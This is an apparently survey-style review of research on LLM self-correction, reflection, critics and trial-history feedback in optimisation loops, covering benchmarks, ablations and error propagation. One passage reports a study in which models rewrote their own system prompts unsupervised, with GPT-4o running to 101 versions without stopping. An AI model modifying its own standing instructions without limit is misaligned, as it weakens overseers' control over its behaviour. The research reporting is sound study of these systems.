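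Results differed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% of the multiple-choice questions right at first and 13.5% after revision, which was not a statistically significant difference. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 12% of its wrong ones, which looks more like answering again than correcting. The score rose only because there were so few right answers to lose, as the formula for repeated revision predicts.

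In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233 across five models that do not reason at length before answering. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where more right answers were at risk, and by 1.1% on hard ones. In this field, checking a solution takes nearly the same knowledge and care as producing it. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues likewise found larger gains on tasks whose answers were easier to check. Two language models rated how checkable each task was, so this is only rough support.

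Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gain less from being asked to revise their answers. In tests by Stav and colleagues, the strongest model was Gemini Pro, in version 2.5 or 3 depending on the task. Revision raised its score from 97% to 100% on the satisfiability problems, from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and from 34.2% to 35.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, though the last gain could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small gains is that such a model already corrects itself while reasoning. The remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by Li found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

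Studies of small reasoning models had similar results. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that self-refinement can correct a wrong line of reasoning when the model could already reach a successful continuation. If the model lacks a fact, more reasoning may not supply it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, beyond some point, accuracy falls as a self-correcting model writes more, in both small reasoning models and ordinary ones.

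Using a second model as critic doesn't necessarily make the evaluation independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique from a separate model call is still an inference from largely the same record, unless the critic receives new information. By that standard, many systems that appear to have an external evaluator rely on self-evaluation.

### Revising a prompt that has not failed

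A model's judgement of its own work also determines when an unsupervised loop stops. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their behaviour. Each model started with an empty prompt, no benchmark and no failure to repair. It drafted a replacement, tried it out in conversations with itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished.

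The instructions came in three versions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to create a better version of itself, letting it decide what "better" meant. Each model had three runs per version, 54 in all, and each run was normally limited to 20 revisions.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs. Opus usually stopped within three revisions, and called it "dishonest" to make further changes without evidence of a problem. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one of the other eight by hand, and it reached 101 versions, still adding items such as frameworks for calming a crisis. Grok-4 stopped when it had no goal or was asked to be happier, but kept going when asked to improve. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro fell between these extremes, with Gemini switching back and forth between elaborate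 personas.

The number of rounds depended more on which model was running than on the goal it had been given. A builder who lets the model decide when to stop is therefore in effect setting the budget by choosing the model. The finding doesn't show that the Claude models judged better, because without an outside score, we can't tell whether a loop that ended after two rounds had finished the task or stopped too early. The models also differ in age and in hidden instructions from their providers, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference explains when they stop.

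### Diagnosing a failure from a trace

Diagnosis differs from self-judgement because the model has evidence to read. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) is the best-controlled test of diagnosis. Following Reflexion and ReEvo, it separates the diagnosis from the repair. The loop writes short programs that control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander. One model, the critic, looks at an image of what the program did and writes a diagnosis. Another, the actor, uses the diagnosis to rewrite the program but never sees the image.

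The ablation removes the critic and uses the saved calls for more proposals, so both versions get the same number of model calls. Few ablations of reflection control for this. Over ten pairs of runs with up to 100 calls each, the median number of calls needed to solve the task was as follows.

| Task | With the critic | Without the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-jointed arm) | 13 | 28 |
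| Pendulum (balance upright) | 20 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 24 | 43 |

The critic used about 40% of the calls, so the full loop tried far fewer programs. On Lunar Lander, it evaluated 27 programs in 50 calls, against 48 without the critic, and still scored higher. The advantage depends on the budget. With 100 calls on Lunar Lander, both versions reached similar final scores, so diagnosis only made the search faster. With only 20 calls on Acrobot, each version solved the task in six of ten runs.

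Wang controlled for computation but not for information, because removing the critic also removed the image and left the actor with only a few numbers about the parent program. The rival system MLES, which shows the image to the same model call that writes the code, needed 41, 53 and 49 calls on the three tasks. That suggests the separate diagnosis mattered as well as the image, but MLES differs from REFLEX in other ways too; for example, it has no library of reusable code. A decisive test would remove the critic, still give the actor the image, and change nothing else.

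*GEPA* (2025) diagnoses problems in prompts and revises them. It runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of examples, then has a language model revise the prompt using the outputs, scores and any written feedback. If the new prompt does better on that batch, GEPA tests it further. The same call produces the diagnosis and the revision, so an experimenter cannot simply delete one and keep the other.

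*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared reflection with merging two existing prompts, the loop's other way of making candidates. Reflection brought the larger gain per step on every task and with both models tested. With a Qwen model, its average gain was about ten times that of merging, while with a GPT model, merging was slightly harmful on average. Merging may still help later by giving reflection better prompts to revise. The comparison doesn't show whether reading the failures made the revisions good, since a model asked to rewrite a prompt without seeing any failures might also beat merging.

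The same work limited the reflecting model's output to 2,000 tokens. The limit cut off 61 outputs, and the loop accepted none of them. This may be because long reflections contain useful material, as *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* suggests, or simply because the cut-off prompts were incomplete. The loop's own check also does not settle the value of a revision. *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes that a prompt that improves on the small batch may not improve on the full validation set.

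### When the model can investigate

A trace often contains the symptom of a failure but not its cause. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore use a coding agent as the reflecting model so that it can investigate. In their system, CoCoEvolve, the agent can look up earlier programs from the search, query the live database and test a draft before submitting it. They call this combination meta-reflection.

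The main test was DABStep, a benchmark of questions about payment processing whose rules are spread across documents and data. The starting agent answered 31.3% of 150 held-out questions correctly. After 100 rounds, GEPA raised this to 39.3%, a rival loop called Meta-Harness to 78.7% and CoCoEvolve to 91.3%. On six data-processing tasks, CoCoEvolve beat the best rival by between 0.2 and 10 percentage points. On a data engineering benchmark, CoCoEvolve solved 77.4% of the test tasks and GEPA solved 73.6%, a difference of two tasks. The "production systems" in the title are agents and pipelines of the kind companies run, but these scores come from benchmarks, not live use.

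In one example, the agent had to add up fees on many transactions to answer some of the questions. GEPA's text-only reflection improved the agent's instructions but left its fee calculator unchanged, so the agent called the calculator 26 times, added the results without a tool and got 19.51 instead of 19.36. CoCoEvolve's agent queried the database, found errors in its interpretation of the rules and built a tool that calculated the total.

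An ablation on DABStep tested some of these abilities separately. All three versions kept the part of the system that reviews the search and suggests new directions. In the most limited version, the model wrote each revision in one call, using only the text in its prompt. In 100 rounds, none of its revisions passed the first check, so it ended with the starting agent's 47 correct answers out of 150. A version that could edit step by step and query the database reached 98. The full version, which could also run its draft before submitting it, reached 137.

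Each version had one run on DABStep, but the versions ranked in the same order on a geometry problem with three runs each. The task was to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Average scores were 0.0260, 0.0270 and 0.0307, with standard deviations below 0.0004. About 4% of scored edits made the program worse in the full version, compared with about a quarter in one run of the most limited version.

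This ablation deliberately changes both information and computation, so it cannot measure the value of writing a diagnosis down. It does suggest that the written diagnosis alone was not enough. On DABStep, the limited version sometimes identified real problems in the instructions, but it could not look up the facts it needed or check whether a repair worked.

The headline comparison also warrants some caution, because a second run of the full system with the same settings scored 76.0% (114 of 150 questions). That is still far above GEPA's score but below the 78.7% from Meta-Harness, whose agent could also test its own work.

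### Redirecting a stalled search

In some loops, reflection happens only when progress stops. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 tries to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. When the agent stalls or repeats unproductive edits, a supervising step reviews the whole run and suggests several new directions.

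Switching off the supervision step made the resulting kernels much slower. After 24 hours, the full system's kernel for one part of text generation took 18.39 microseconds, compared with 34.57 for the version without supervision. For a second kernel, used in a model built from many specialised sub-networks, the times were 327 and 484 microseconds. Removing the agent's library of manuals and example code instead raised the times only to 18.84 and 374 microseconds.

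Both versions had the same 24 hours, the same model and access to the same past programs, so the supervisor added little new information. It may, however, have looked at the existing information afresh. Chen and colleagues describe agents that fixed one compiler error and then hit another, or that alternated between fast kernels that gave wrong results and slow kernels that gave correct ones. An agent busy with the next error could easily miss such a pattern.

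However, they report only one time for each version of each kernel, with no repeats. The gaps are large enough that luck seems unlikely to explain all of them, but two pairs of runs are too few to estimate how much it explains. The experiment also does not show whether the review had to be intelligent. A simple timer that prompted the agent to abandon its current idea might have produced part of the gain. REFLEX uses a roughly similar rule, which forces two unusual proposals after 12 programs in a row fail to set a new record.

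*AdaEvolve* (2026) offers some evidence from another system for evolving programs that reflection helps. The system has several ways of adapting to slow progress, and the paper reports tests that removed them one at a time on two problems, circle packing and signal processing. Removing the step in which a model reflects on a stalled search and proposes new tactics gave the worst result on both problems.

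Reflection compares less favourably in CoCoEvolve, where a reflector looks for stagnation and can ask for a new direction. On a signal-processing task, Yoo and colleagues describe a search that was stuck for 26 rounds until the reflector asked for a new idea, after which the score jumped from 0.753 to 0.775. Yet when they ran the same task with the reflector switched off, for a different ablation, the search reached 0.768, compared with an average of 0.766 with the reflector on. The search could therefore do as well without the reflector, though a single run can't prove that the reflector was useless. Similarly, in Qu and Lu's experiments, reviewing the record every five rounds did not improve on the plain loop.

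These results could be consistent. Both AVO and CoCoEvolve let the agent read past programs, but AVO's agent worked through one long history of its own edits, which may have made it harder for the agent to notice a stall. CoCoEvolve draws its starting points from a varied population, which already sends the search in different directions. None of the experiments here tested this explanation.

### Summarising many trials

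A reflection can also use lessons from many trials to guide later proposals. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents LB-MCTS, a system that chooses a machine-learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset. Some proposals come from a language model and the rest from Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method that fits a statistical model to past results. After most of its own proposals, the language model compares the new result with selected earlier trials and writes down what worked, what failed and what to try next.

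The ablation removed the reflection step on ten datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and 300 evaluations per search. The full system's average rank by best validation score was 1.1, compared with 1.7 for the version without reflection. The two versions performed similarly at first, and the gap widened after about 110 evaluations.

With two versions, the average ranks should add up to 3 unless some datasets ended in a tie. If tied versions share first place, the figures mean that the full system won on seven datasets, lost on one and tied on two. That is a fairly consistent advantage, but a split at least this uneven in eight decided comparisons would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Ranks also don't show the size of the gain, and the search was trying to raise the validation scores.

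Removing the reflections took away little raw information, because the proposer still saw past settings and their scores. This helps isolate the effect of the written lessons. But the ablation also removed computation, since each reflection needs an extra model call. The extra time was modest in these searches, where an average evaluation took 63 seconds and the language model's work about 14. Still, a fair control would have let the proposer think for longer before each proposal. The gap appeared late, which fits Xu and colleagues' interpretation that lessons build up over a search.

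The CoCoEvolve results are less encouraging for summaries alone. Yoo and colleagues varied what the agent could learn about earlier rounds. Every version of the agent saw the program it was about to revise. Some also received a ledger, a short summary of recent strategies and how much each had changed the score, and some had tools to look up old programs and the reasoning behind them. The table shows the result of one 100-round run of each version on the signal-processing task and on DABStep.

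| History available to the agent | Signal processing (score) | DABStep (correct of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 116 |
| Ledger only | 0.707 | 99 |
| Look-up tools only | 0.749 | 119 |
| Ledger and tools | 0.768 | 137 |

On signal processing, the ledger helped and the look-up tools helped more. On DABStep, the agent with only the ledger had the worst of the four scores, possibly because many of the ledger's numbers were estimates. The system tested each program on a sample of questions, estimated its score on the rest, and kept revising that estimate. One program scored 17.7% when tested but was later listed in the ledger at 40.1%. An agent with look-up tools could inspect such a program, but an agent with only the ledger had to rely on the listed score.

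Bad luck may explain the difference between the two runs equally well. Early in the ledger-only run, the agent found and repaired a real fault, an outdated list of merchants in its instructions. The loop tested that revision on an unrelated question, where it brought no improvement, so the loop discarded it and later programs inherited the fault. In the run with no history, the same repair happened to improve the result on the question being tested, so the loop kept it.

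The repeat run of the full system answered 114 questions correctly, just below the version with no history. Runs of the same set-up vary so much that the DABStep column cannot be used to rank the four versions, and even the 38-question gap between the ledger alone and the full system is hard to interpret.

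## Experiments on whether the model learns from past trials

A loop that keeps only improvements can find better solutions even if the model proposing them learns nothing from past trials. To test whether the model does learn, researchers hide the trial history, falsify it, or vary how much of it the model sees.

### Runs with and without a history

Early evidence came from OPRO, a loop that gives its proposer a sorted list of past prompts and their scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested it on GSM8K with smaller models, using the same model as proposer and scorer. With LLaMA-2-70B, the loop's best instruction scored 28.0%, against 39.4% for "Let's think step by step." The loop's instructions also scored lower than the standard phrase with Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2-13B, but five points higher with LLaMA-2-7B. With Gemini Pro, a larger model run for comparison, the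 best instruction scored 76.9%, against 71.3% for the standard phrase. In a separate test, LLaMA-2-13B was given a list of past guesses and told to fit a line, but its output was a message saying that its gradient descent was not working and requesting help. These models are long out of date, and a weak scorer may explain some of the failures.

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with and without a history. In twenty of the tasks, taken from the competition site Kaggle, the model revises a script that trains a predictor, for example of house prices. The other ten are combinatorial problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and all are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For these, the model has to write out the answer, such as an order of cities, without running any code.

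In runs with a history, the prompt includes earlier solutions, their scores and any error messages, while in the other runs the model makes each attempt independently. The table shows, for six of the models, the number of tasks on which the history led to the better result after 5, 10 and 20 steps.

| Model | Machine learning (of 20) | Combinatorial (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13, 13, 18 | 5, 4, 4 |
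| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14, 14, 14 | 8, 8, 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 12, 12, 11 | 6, 5, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15, 15, 15 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9, 7, 6 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8, 7, 6 | 6, 7, 8 |

On the machine-learning tasks, history helped the larger models, and slightly more in longer runs. With a history, a group of ten models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, won an average of 12.3 out of 20 tasks after 5 steps, 13.3 after 10 and 13.8 after 20. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models did worse with a history, and their losses grew with the number of steps.

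On the combinatorial problems, the same ten models won 5.7 tasks out of 10 after 5 steps and 5.6 after 20, so a longer history brought no further advantage. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and an expert's heuristic scores 1, after 20 steps they averaged 0.61 with a history and 0.59 without one. Li and colleagues write that the search often degenerates into "random search with memory". In one problem, the model has to find a closed route through a network that visits each point once. When a route had one missing link, the models often discarded the whole route and wrote a new one, whereas a person would repair the link.

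A history of past trials helped some models avoid invalid answers. After 20 steps, 38% of Qwen2.5-3B's combinatorial answers were invalid with a history and 58% without. This difference probably explains why such a weak model won eight of the ten problems. An error message such as "node visited twice" is easier to act on than a valid route that is too long.

The machine-learning result is less certain than it looks. For a single model, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. Nearly all the larger models show a difference in the same direction, but they were tested on the same 20 tasks, so their results are not independent. GPT-4o's 18 wins are very unlikely to be luck, but in separate runs at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, it won 13, 9 and 10 tasks with a history, and Grok 3 won 9, 11 and 8. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature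 weakens the effect of the feedback, which roughly fits GPT-4o's results but doesn't fit Grok 3's.

The design also has a confound, because removing the history removes the earlier solutions, so the model can no longer build on its best script. Some of the gain from history may come from accumulating edits, which doesn't require understanding why earlier ones worked. This would fit the combinatorial results, since a model that rewrites its answer from scratch benefits little from having the old one.

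The newest models in the benchmark date from 2025. Li and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and the Gemini 3 series, and stronger models have since appeared. A current coding agent would normally solve a routing problem by writing a program, which the benchmark does not allow.

### Shuffled and hidden scores

A more precise test keeps the history in the prompt but shuffles which score goes with which setting. For example, if learning rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 scored 80, 83 and 85, the shuffled record lists the same rates and scores but pairs them wrongly. The prompt still shows which settings have been tried and what range of scores to expect, and its length is unchanged.

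If the next proposals stay the same when scores are paired with the wrong settings, the proposals do not depend on which setting earned which score. If the proposals change but the final results do not, the scores affect the proposals without improving the results. If the final results get worse, the true pairing was useful, although part of the fall may come from the wrong pairing misleading the model. Comparing with a run that hides the scores helps separate these two effects.

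*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) reports evidence that an optimiser learns from past trials, though the optimiser is a network trained for optimisation rather than a language model. Shuffling the past rewards reduced the average best reward found from 410.9 to 341.1, or 17%, and setting them all to zero reduced performance by 34.8%. Shuffling reduced performance by about 37% on one control task but hardly at all on another. Replacing the rewards with their ranks made hardly any difference, so this optimiser mainly uses how past results rank against each other.

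*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) gave randomised feedback to five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, as they made experimental choices such as which genes to perturb. The models were insensitive to the feedback and did worse than classical methods.

Newer models seem better at using past results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested several on a similar task, in which they had to find the genes that matter in a laboratory screen. When the prompt still listed the genes already tested but omitted their results, every model performed worse. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models gained substantially from experimental feedback. Better models are a more likely explanation for the change since 2025 than the difference in controls, though the tasks differed too. Removing results instead of replacing them with false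 ones cannot explain the change, because a model that uses results should do at least as badly with false results as with none. A system trained specifically to adapt to feedback still beat the language models.

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, looked at single decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose 12 settings for fine-tuning a network that predicts how a physical system evolves, with 20 trials per search. The researchers went back to decisions the model had already made, shuffled the scores in the prompt and asked for the next proposal again. They measured how far a new proposal a′ lay from the original a with

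d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| + m),

where the sum runs over the eight numerical settings, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is how many of the four categorical settings differ.

Shuffling moved the proposals by a median of 0.085 more than a control that only rewrote the scores in scientific notation. This is about as much as changing one categorical setting, which adds 1/12, or 0.083. The difference was positive in all 18 searches. One setting, the number of steps ahead that the network predicts during training, changed in 49.6% of proposals after shuffling and in 14.4% when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

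The model therefore responded to the scores. The experiment cannot show whether it responded sensibly, because the researchers never continued a search from a shuffled record. It also doesn't show how much the feedback contributed to the final result. The model's typical first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, already beat 91.7% of randomly chosen configurations. The first proposal also depended on how the task was described. Describing one equation instead of another doubled the median learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001.

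*FGSS-BO* (2026) ran shuffled searches to the end. In its system, a language model keeps a set of hypotheses about where good settings lie. The control shuffled the results used to update these hypotheses, but the part of the system that predicts scores kept the true record. Over six pairs of runs, the shuffled version progressed faster at first and the true version reached a higher average final score, but neither difference was statistically clear. This was a weak form of the control because the true record was still available elsewhere in the system.

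In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), feedback had a clearer benefit. The language model proposes scientific models, and a numerical program fits them to data. The experiment varied whether the language model saw the probability the program currently assigned to each scientific model and the program's diagnosis of where predictions went wrong. On both benchmarks, the final error was lowest when the language model saw both and highest when it saw neither, even though the numerical program ran in every version.

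More detailed feedback does not necessarily improve results more than a plain score does. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a controller based on Claude Opus 5 on 36 sets of protein measurements, with three runs on each. One version received reflective feedback in words and another received only a scalar score. The main measure was a transformed rank correlation between predictions and measurements. On one data split, both versions averaged 0.590, and on a harder split they averaged 0.461 and 0.446.

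### How much of the past to show

A proposer that draws sound conclusions from its evidence should usually do better with more evidence per round. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* by varying the length of each record and the number of examples per update, two choices that builders rarely report. They also varied the loop's starting program.

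One experiment varied the length of the record that a model used to revise its Python programs for playing Atari games. The model revised each program either after a single move and its immediate reward or after a longer stretch of play. Over five trials per game, longer records gave better results in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single-move records did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. A longer record can show delayed consequences, such as those of a badly timed shot in Space Invaders, but the model then revises the program less often.

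In a test of batch size, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw 1, 3 or 5 examples each time it updated a prompt and the code that extracts the answers. Larger batches often led to faster progress early on, which then levelled off. On held-out questions from eight reasoning tasks, one example per update was best on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on two. Average accuracy across the tasks was 37% with one example, 32% with three and 36% with five. All versions had the same number of updates, so the larger batches used three or five times as many examples without improving average accuracy.

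On two Kaggle tasks, the loop started with a program written either as one function or as a pipeline of separate functions. On Spaceship Titanic, where the task is to predict which passengers vanished, the best pipeline beat 86.6% of leaderboard submissions and the best single function beat 72.7%. On house prices, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of submissions to the pipeline's 54.6%. These are the best of five runs. The average accuracies on Spaceship Titanic were almost identical, at 79.65% and 79.69%, so the reversal between tasks may reflect a few lucky runs as much as the design.

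Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together, with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and carried out command-line tasks. The researchers tested every combination of two starting harnesses, batches of 1, 5 or 35 tasks, and 10%, 50% or 100% of each record. Scores on TBLite, the benchmark used for the search, ranged from 0.333 to 0.800. The highest score came from a single-file harness, with five tasks and half of each record. That harness scored only 0.267 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark the loop had not used. The best score on that benchmark was 0.400, from a four-module harness with five tasks and full records.

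Each of these scores is based on 15 tasks, so one task changes it by 0.067, and many of the differences amount to two or three tasks. Averages over the six combinations at each length are a little steadier. The average TBLite score was 0.53 when the model saw a tenth of the record, 0.60 when it saw half and 0.47 when it saw all of it, so showing the model everything was not a safe default.

A prompt has limited room, so longer records leave space for fewer tasks. Nie and colleagues approximate its length in tokens as

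C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L),

where B is the number of tasks, L the number of steps shown from each, and the c terms are the tokens taken up by the program, one task's description and one step. In the TBLite experiments, a good value of L was about two thirds of c_task/c_step, or eight steps. The same fraction gave 51 steps on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. At each of five prompt lengths, the combination nearest to this value scored within 0.008 of the best of the three tested. The rule worked less well in the other direction. When the team calibrated it on DeepSWE and applied it to TBLite, it chose a harness that scored 0.441 at one prompt length where another scored 0.626.

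### Whether the model tries uncertain options

A proposer can read its history correctly and still use it badly by staying too close to whatever has worked so far. The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose one setting has averaged 80 over ten noisy trials and another scored 78 in its only trial. The second may well be better, but a proposer that always picks the highest average won't try it again unless the first setting's average falls below 78.

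Conventional optimisers include an explicit correction. The upper confidence bound method, for example, picks the option with the highest value of

μ + κσ,

where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty of that prediction and κ a number that sets how adventurous the search is. If the uncertainties in the example are 1 and 5 and κ is 1, the values are 81 and 83, so the method tries the second setting again. A prompted language model has no such term. Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, cite a 2024 evaluation by Beichen Huang and colleagues in which models swung between sampling almost evenly and settling greedily on one region, depending on the order of the entries in the prompt.

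Their remedy is to split the decision between two model calls. The first reads the history and sets weights for four aims: staying near the best result, trying unexplored regions, spreading out the trials, and learning how the settings affect the score. The second uses those weights to propose the next candidate. They tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on three problems with 30 evaluations each.

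On a simulated robot that pushes objects, the split version beat a single call that did both jobs and came close to the conventional methods. It was also competitive with them at tuning a machine-learning model. It did worse than them on the Rosenbrock function, a smooth test problem with a long curved valley that is best followed in small steps. The strategist treated slow progress along the valley as a stall and shifted weight towards exploration, so the model was using its history but misinterpreting it. The split version also makes two model calls per round, so the comparison with the single call does not show how much of its advantage came from dividing the work rather than from the extra computation.

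Bilevel Autoresearch, the system in which a model can rewrite its own search procedure, shows how narrow a search can become. Qu and Lu saw nearly the same sequence in all three runs of the plain loop. The model tried a larger batch size, which failed, then lowered the weight decay and changed the attention pattern, which helped a little. It spent the rest of the 30 rounds mostly repeating those two changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The large gains came from reducing the batch size instead, to a half or a quarter, which lowered val_bpb by 0.039 to 0.065.

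The model may appear unable to learn from failure only because the plain loop gave it no chance to. According to the published description, the proposer received the current script, the list of editable settings and any guidance, but not the record of past trials. When strategy control was added, a model did review the full record, but this made matters worse in one respect. After an increase in batch size failed, the model froze the batch size altogether, which also ruled out decreasing it.

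In the version that could rewrite its procedure as well, two of three runs found the smaller batch. One had installed tabu search, which temporarily forbids values close to those recently tried, and the other a rule that forces the search to vary different settings in turn. The third run installed a bandit method and gained little. Qu and Lu credit the new code for the gains, but the results from their fourth version weaken that explanation. That version could change its procedure but not its strategy, and its new code was never successfully installed, yet two of its three runs also found the smaller batch. Forcing variety is a plausible remedy for a model that keeps proposing similar values, but these runs do not establish that it caused the gains.

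### Understanding a problem and getting the numbers right

When a model fails to improve on its last attempt, it may have misunderstood the problem, or it may have understood it and slipped in the arithmetic. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, separate the two with problems whose best answers an exact algorithm can compute. In the main one, a transmitter divides a power budget P among K channels to send as much data as possible. With power xᵢ and noise level fᵢ on channel i, the aim is to maximise

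Σ log₂(1 + xᵢ/fᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ P and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The solution is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water over an uneven floor until it reaches a common level w. Each channel receives max(w − fᵢ, 0), with w chosen so that the total equals P.

A program first checks whether an answer is valid, meaning that it has the right format, the right number of entries and no broken constraints. Only then does it compare the answer with the optimum. The overall success rate is therefore

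(share of answers that are valid) × (share of valid answers that are optimal).

A low first factor points to execution errors, while a low second factor suggests that the model understood the problem poorly. Guo and Bereyhi also inspected the invalid answers. With 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini produced an allocation that closely followed the water-filling pattern but added up to 60.45. Gemini 3 Flash's allocation added up to 60.01. As the number of channels grew, the most common error became returning a list of the wrong length.

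On a less familiar problem, finding the nearest point that satisfies several constraints, Gemini's share of valid answers fell from 93.3% with 30 variables to 13.3% with 60, but the valid answers were usually near-optimal. The failures were mostly errors in execution. On a third problem, maximising data sent per unit of energy, fewer of the valid answers were optimal, so the structure of a problem also matters. The evidence that the models worked out that structure themselves is weaker, because the prompt for the main problem told them that balanced levels give a higher total.

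Feedback helped most with execution. After a failed attempt, the program sent the model a description of the error, such as a total that exceeded the budget. With one attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers about half the time at 90 channels. With up to five attempts, it stayed above half up to 130 channels, and Gemini stayed above 90% at 200. Guo and Bereyhi did not compare this with five independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra chances. Some of these errors could also be fixed without another attempt. For example, a line of code that scaled o4-mini's allocation down by 0.8% would have brought it within budget.

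## Experiments on how errors carry forward

An error message can help a model repair its last answer, but the prompt usually contains the failed answer too, which can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. To measure this effect, researchers plant mistakes and observe what the model does next. Mistakes can last longer when they are in a memory that the agent carries from task to task or in an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing.

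### Errors left in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* planted errors in a simple task. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word and adds the word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

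The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat as the record grew longer, even when every earlier answer was right. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not that of errors. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two very large models, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

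Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. This limits what the result implies for optimisation loops, because the proposer in a loop is meant to use the trial history.

Reasoning models do lose accuracy when the task requires them to read a mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions written by other models, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution cut the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51% to 18%. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%. The four sets contained only 60 problems in total, so these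 two small drops are uncertain. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, and two answers are more alike the fewer edits it takes to turn one tree into the other. Models that were shown a wrong solution gave new answers closer to it than the answers they gave without seeing it, though they were not simply copying. A proposer that has just read about a failed candidate may likewise produce a variation on it when a different idea would be better.

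Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the cause in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Instead of using the models' own mistakes, Gumaan altered correct tool calls so that they would fail, and tested every model on the same ones. Once a failed call and its error message were in the prompt, the probability that a model would choose that call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. Most of the harm therefore came from having the text of the call in the prompt, and little from misreading the error. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the far larger models that run optimisation loops. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related pattern in seven open models that answered difficult science questions. The more wrong answers the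 conversation contained, the more likely the models were to repeat one, even though the researchers had picked those answers at random.

It is harder to say how often this happens in realistic work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reviews records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judges that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are subjective readings of runs in which nobody had planted an error, so they can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

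### Clearing or cleaning the context

One remedy is to delete the failed attempt and start again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) estimates the benefit for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software issues. In its model, an attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time in a clean context and 11.3% of the time when the context still contains an earlier failure. Three attempts would then solve 98.6% of tasks with a fresh start each time and 81.2% without, a relative gain of 21%. The real gain is likely to be much smaller, because the calculation gives every task the same chance of success. A task that the language model has already failed once is probably hard, and the language model would often fail it again from a clean start.

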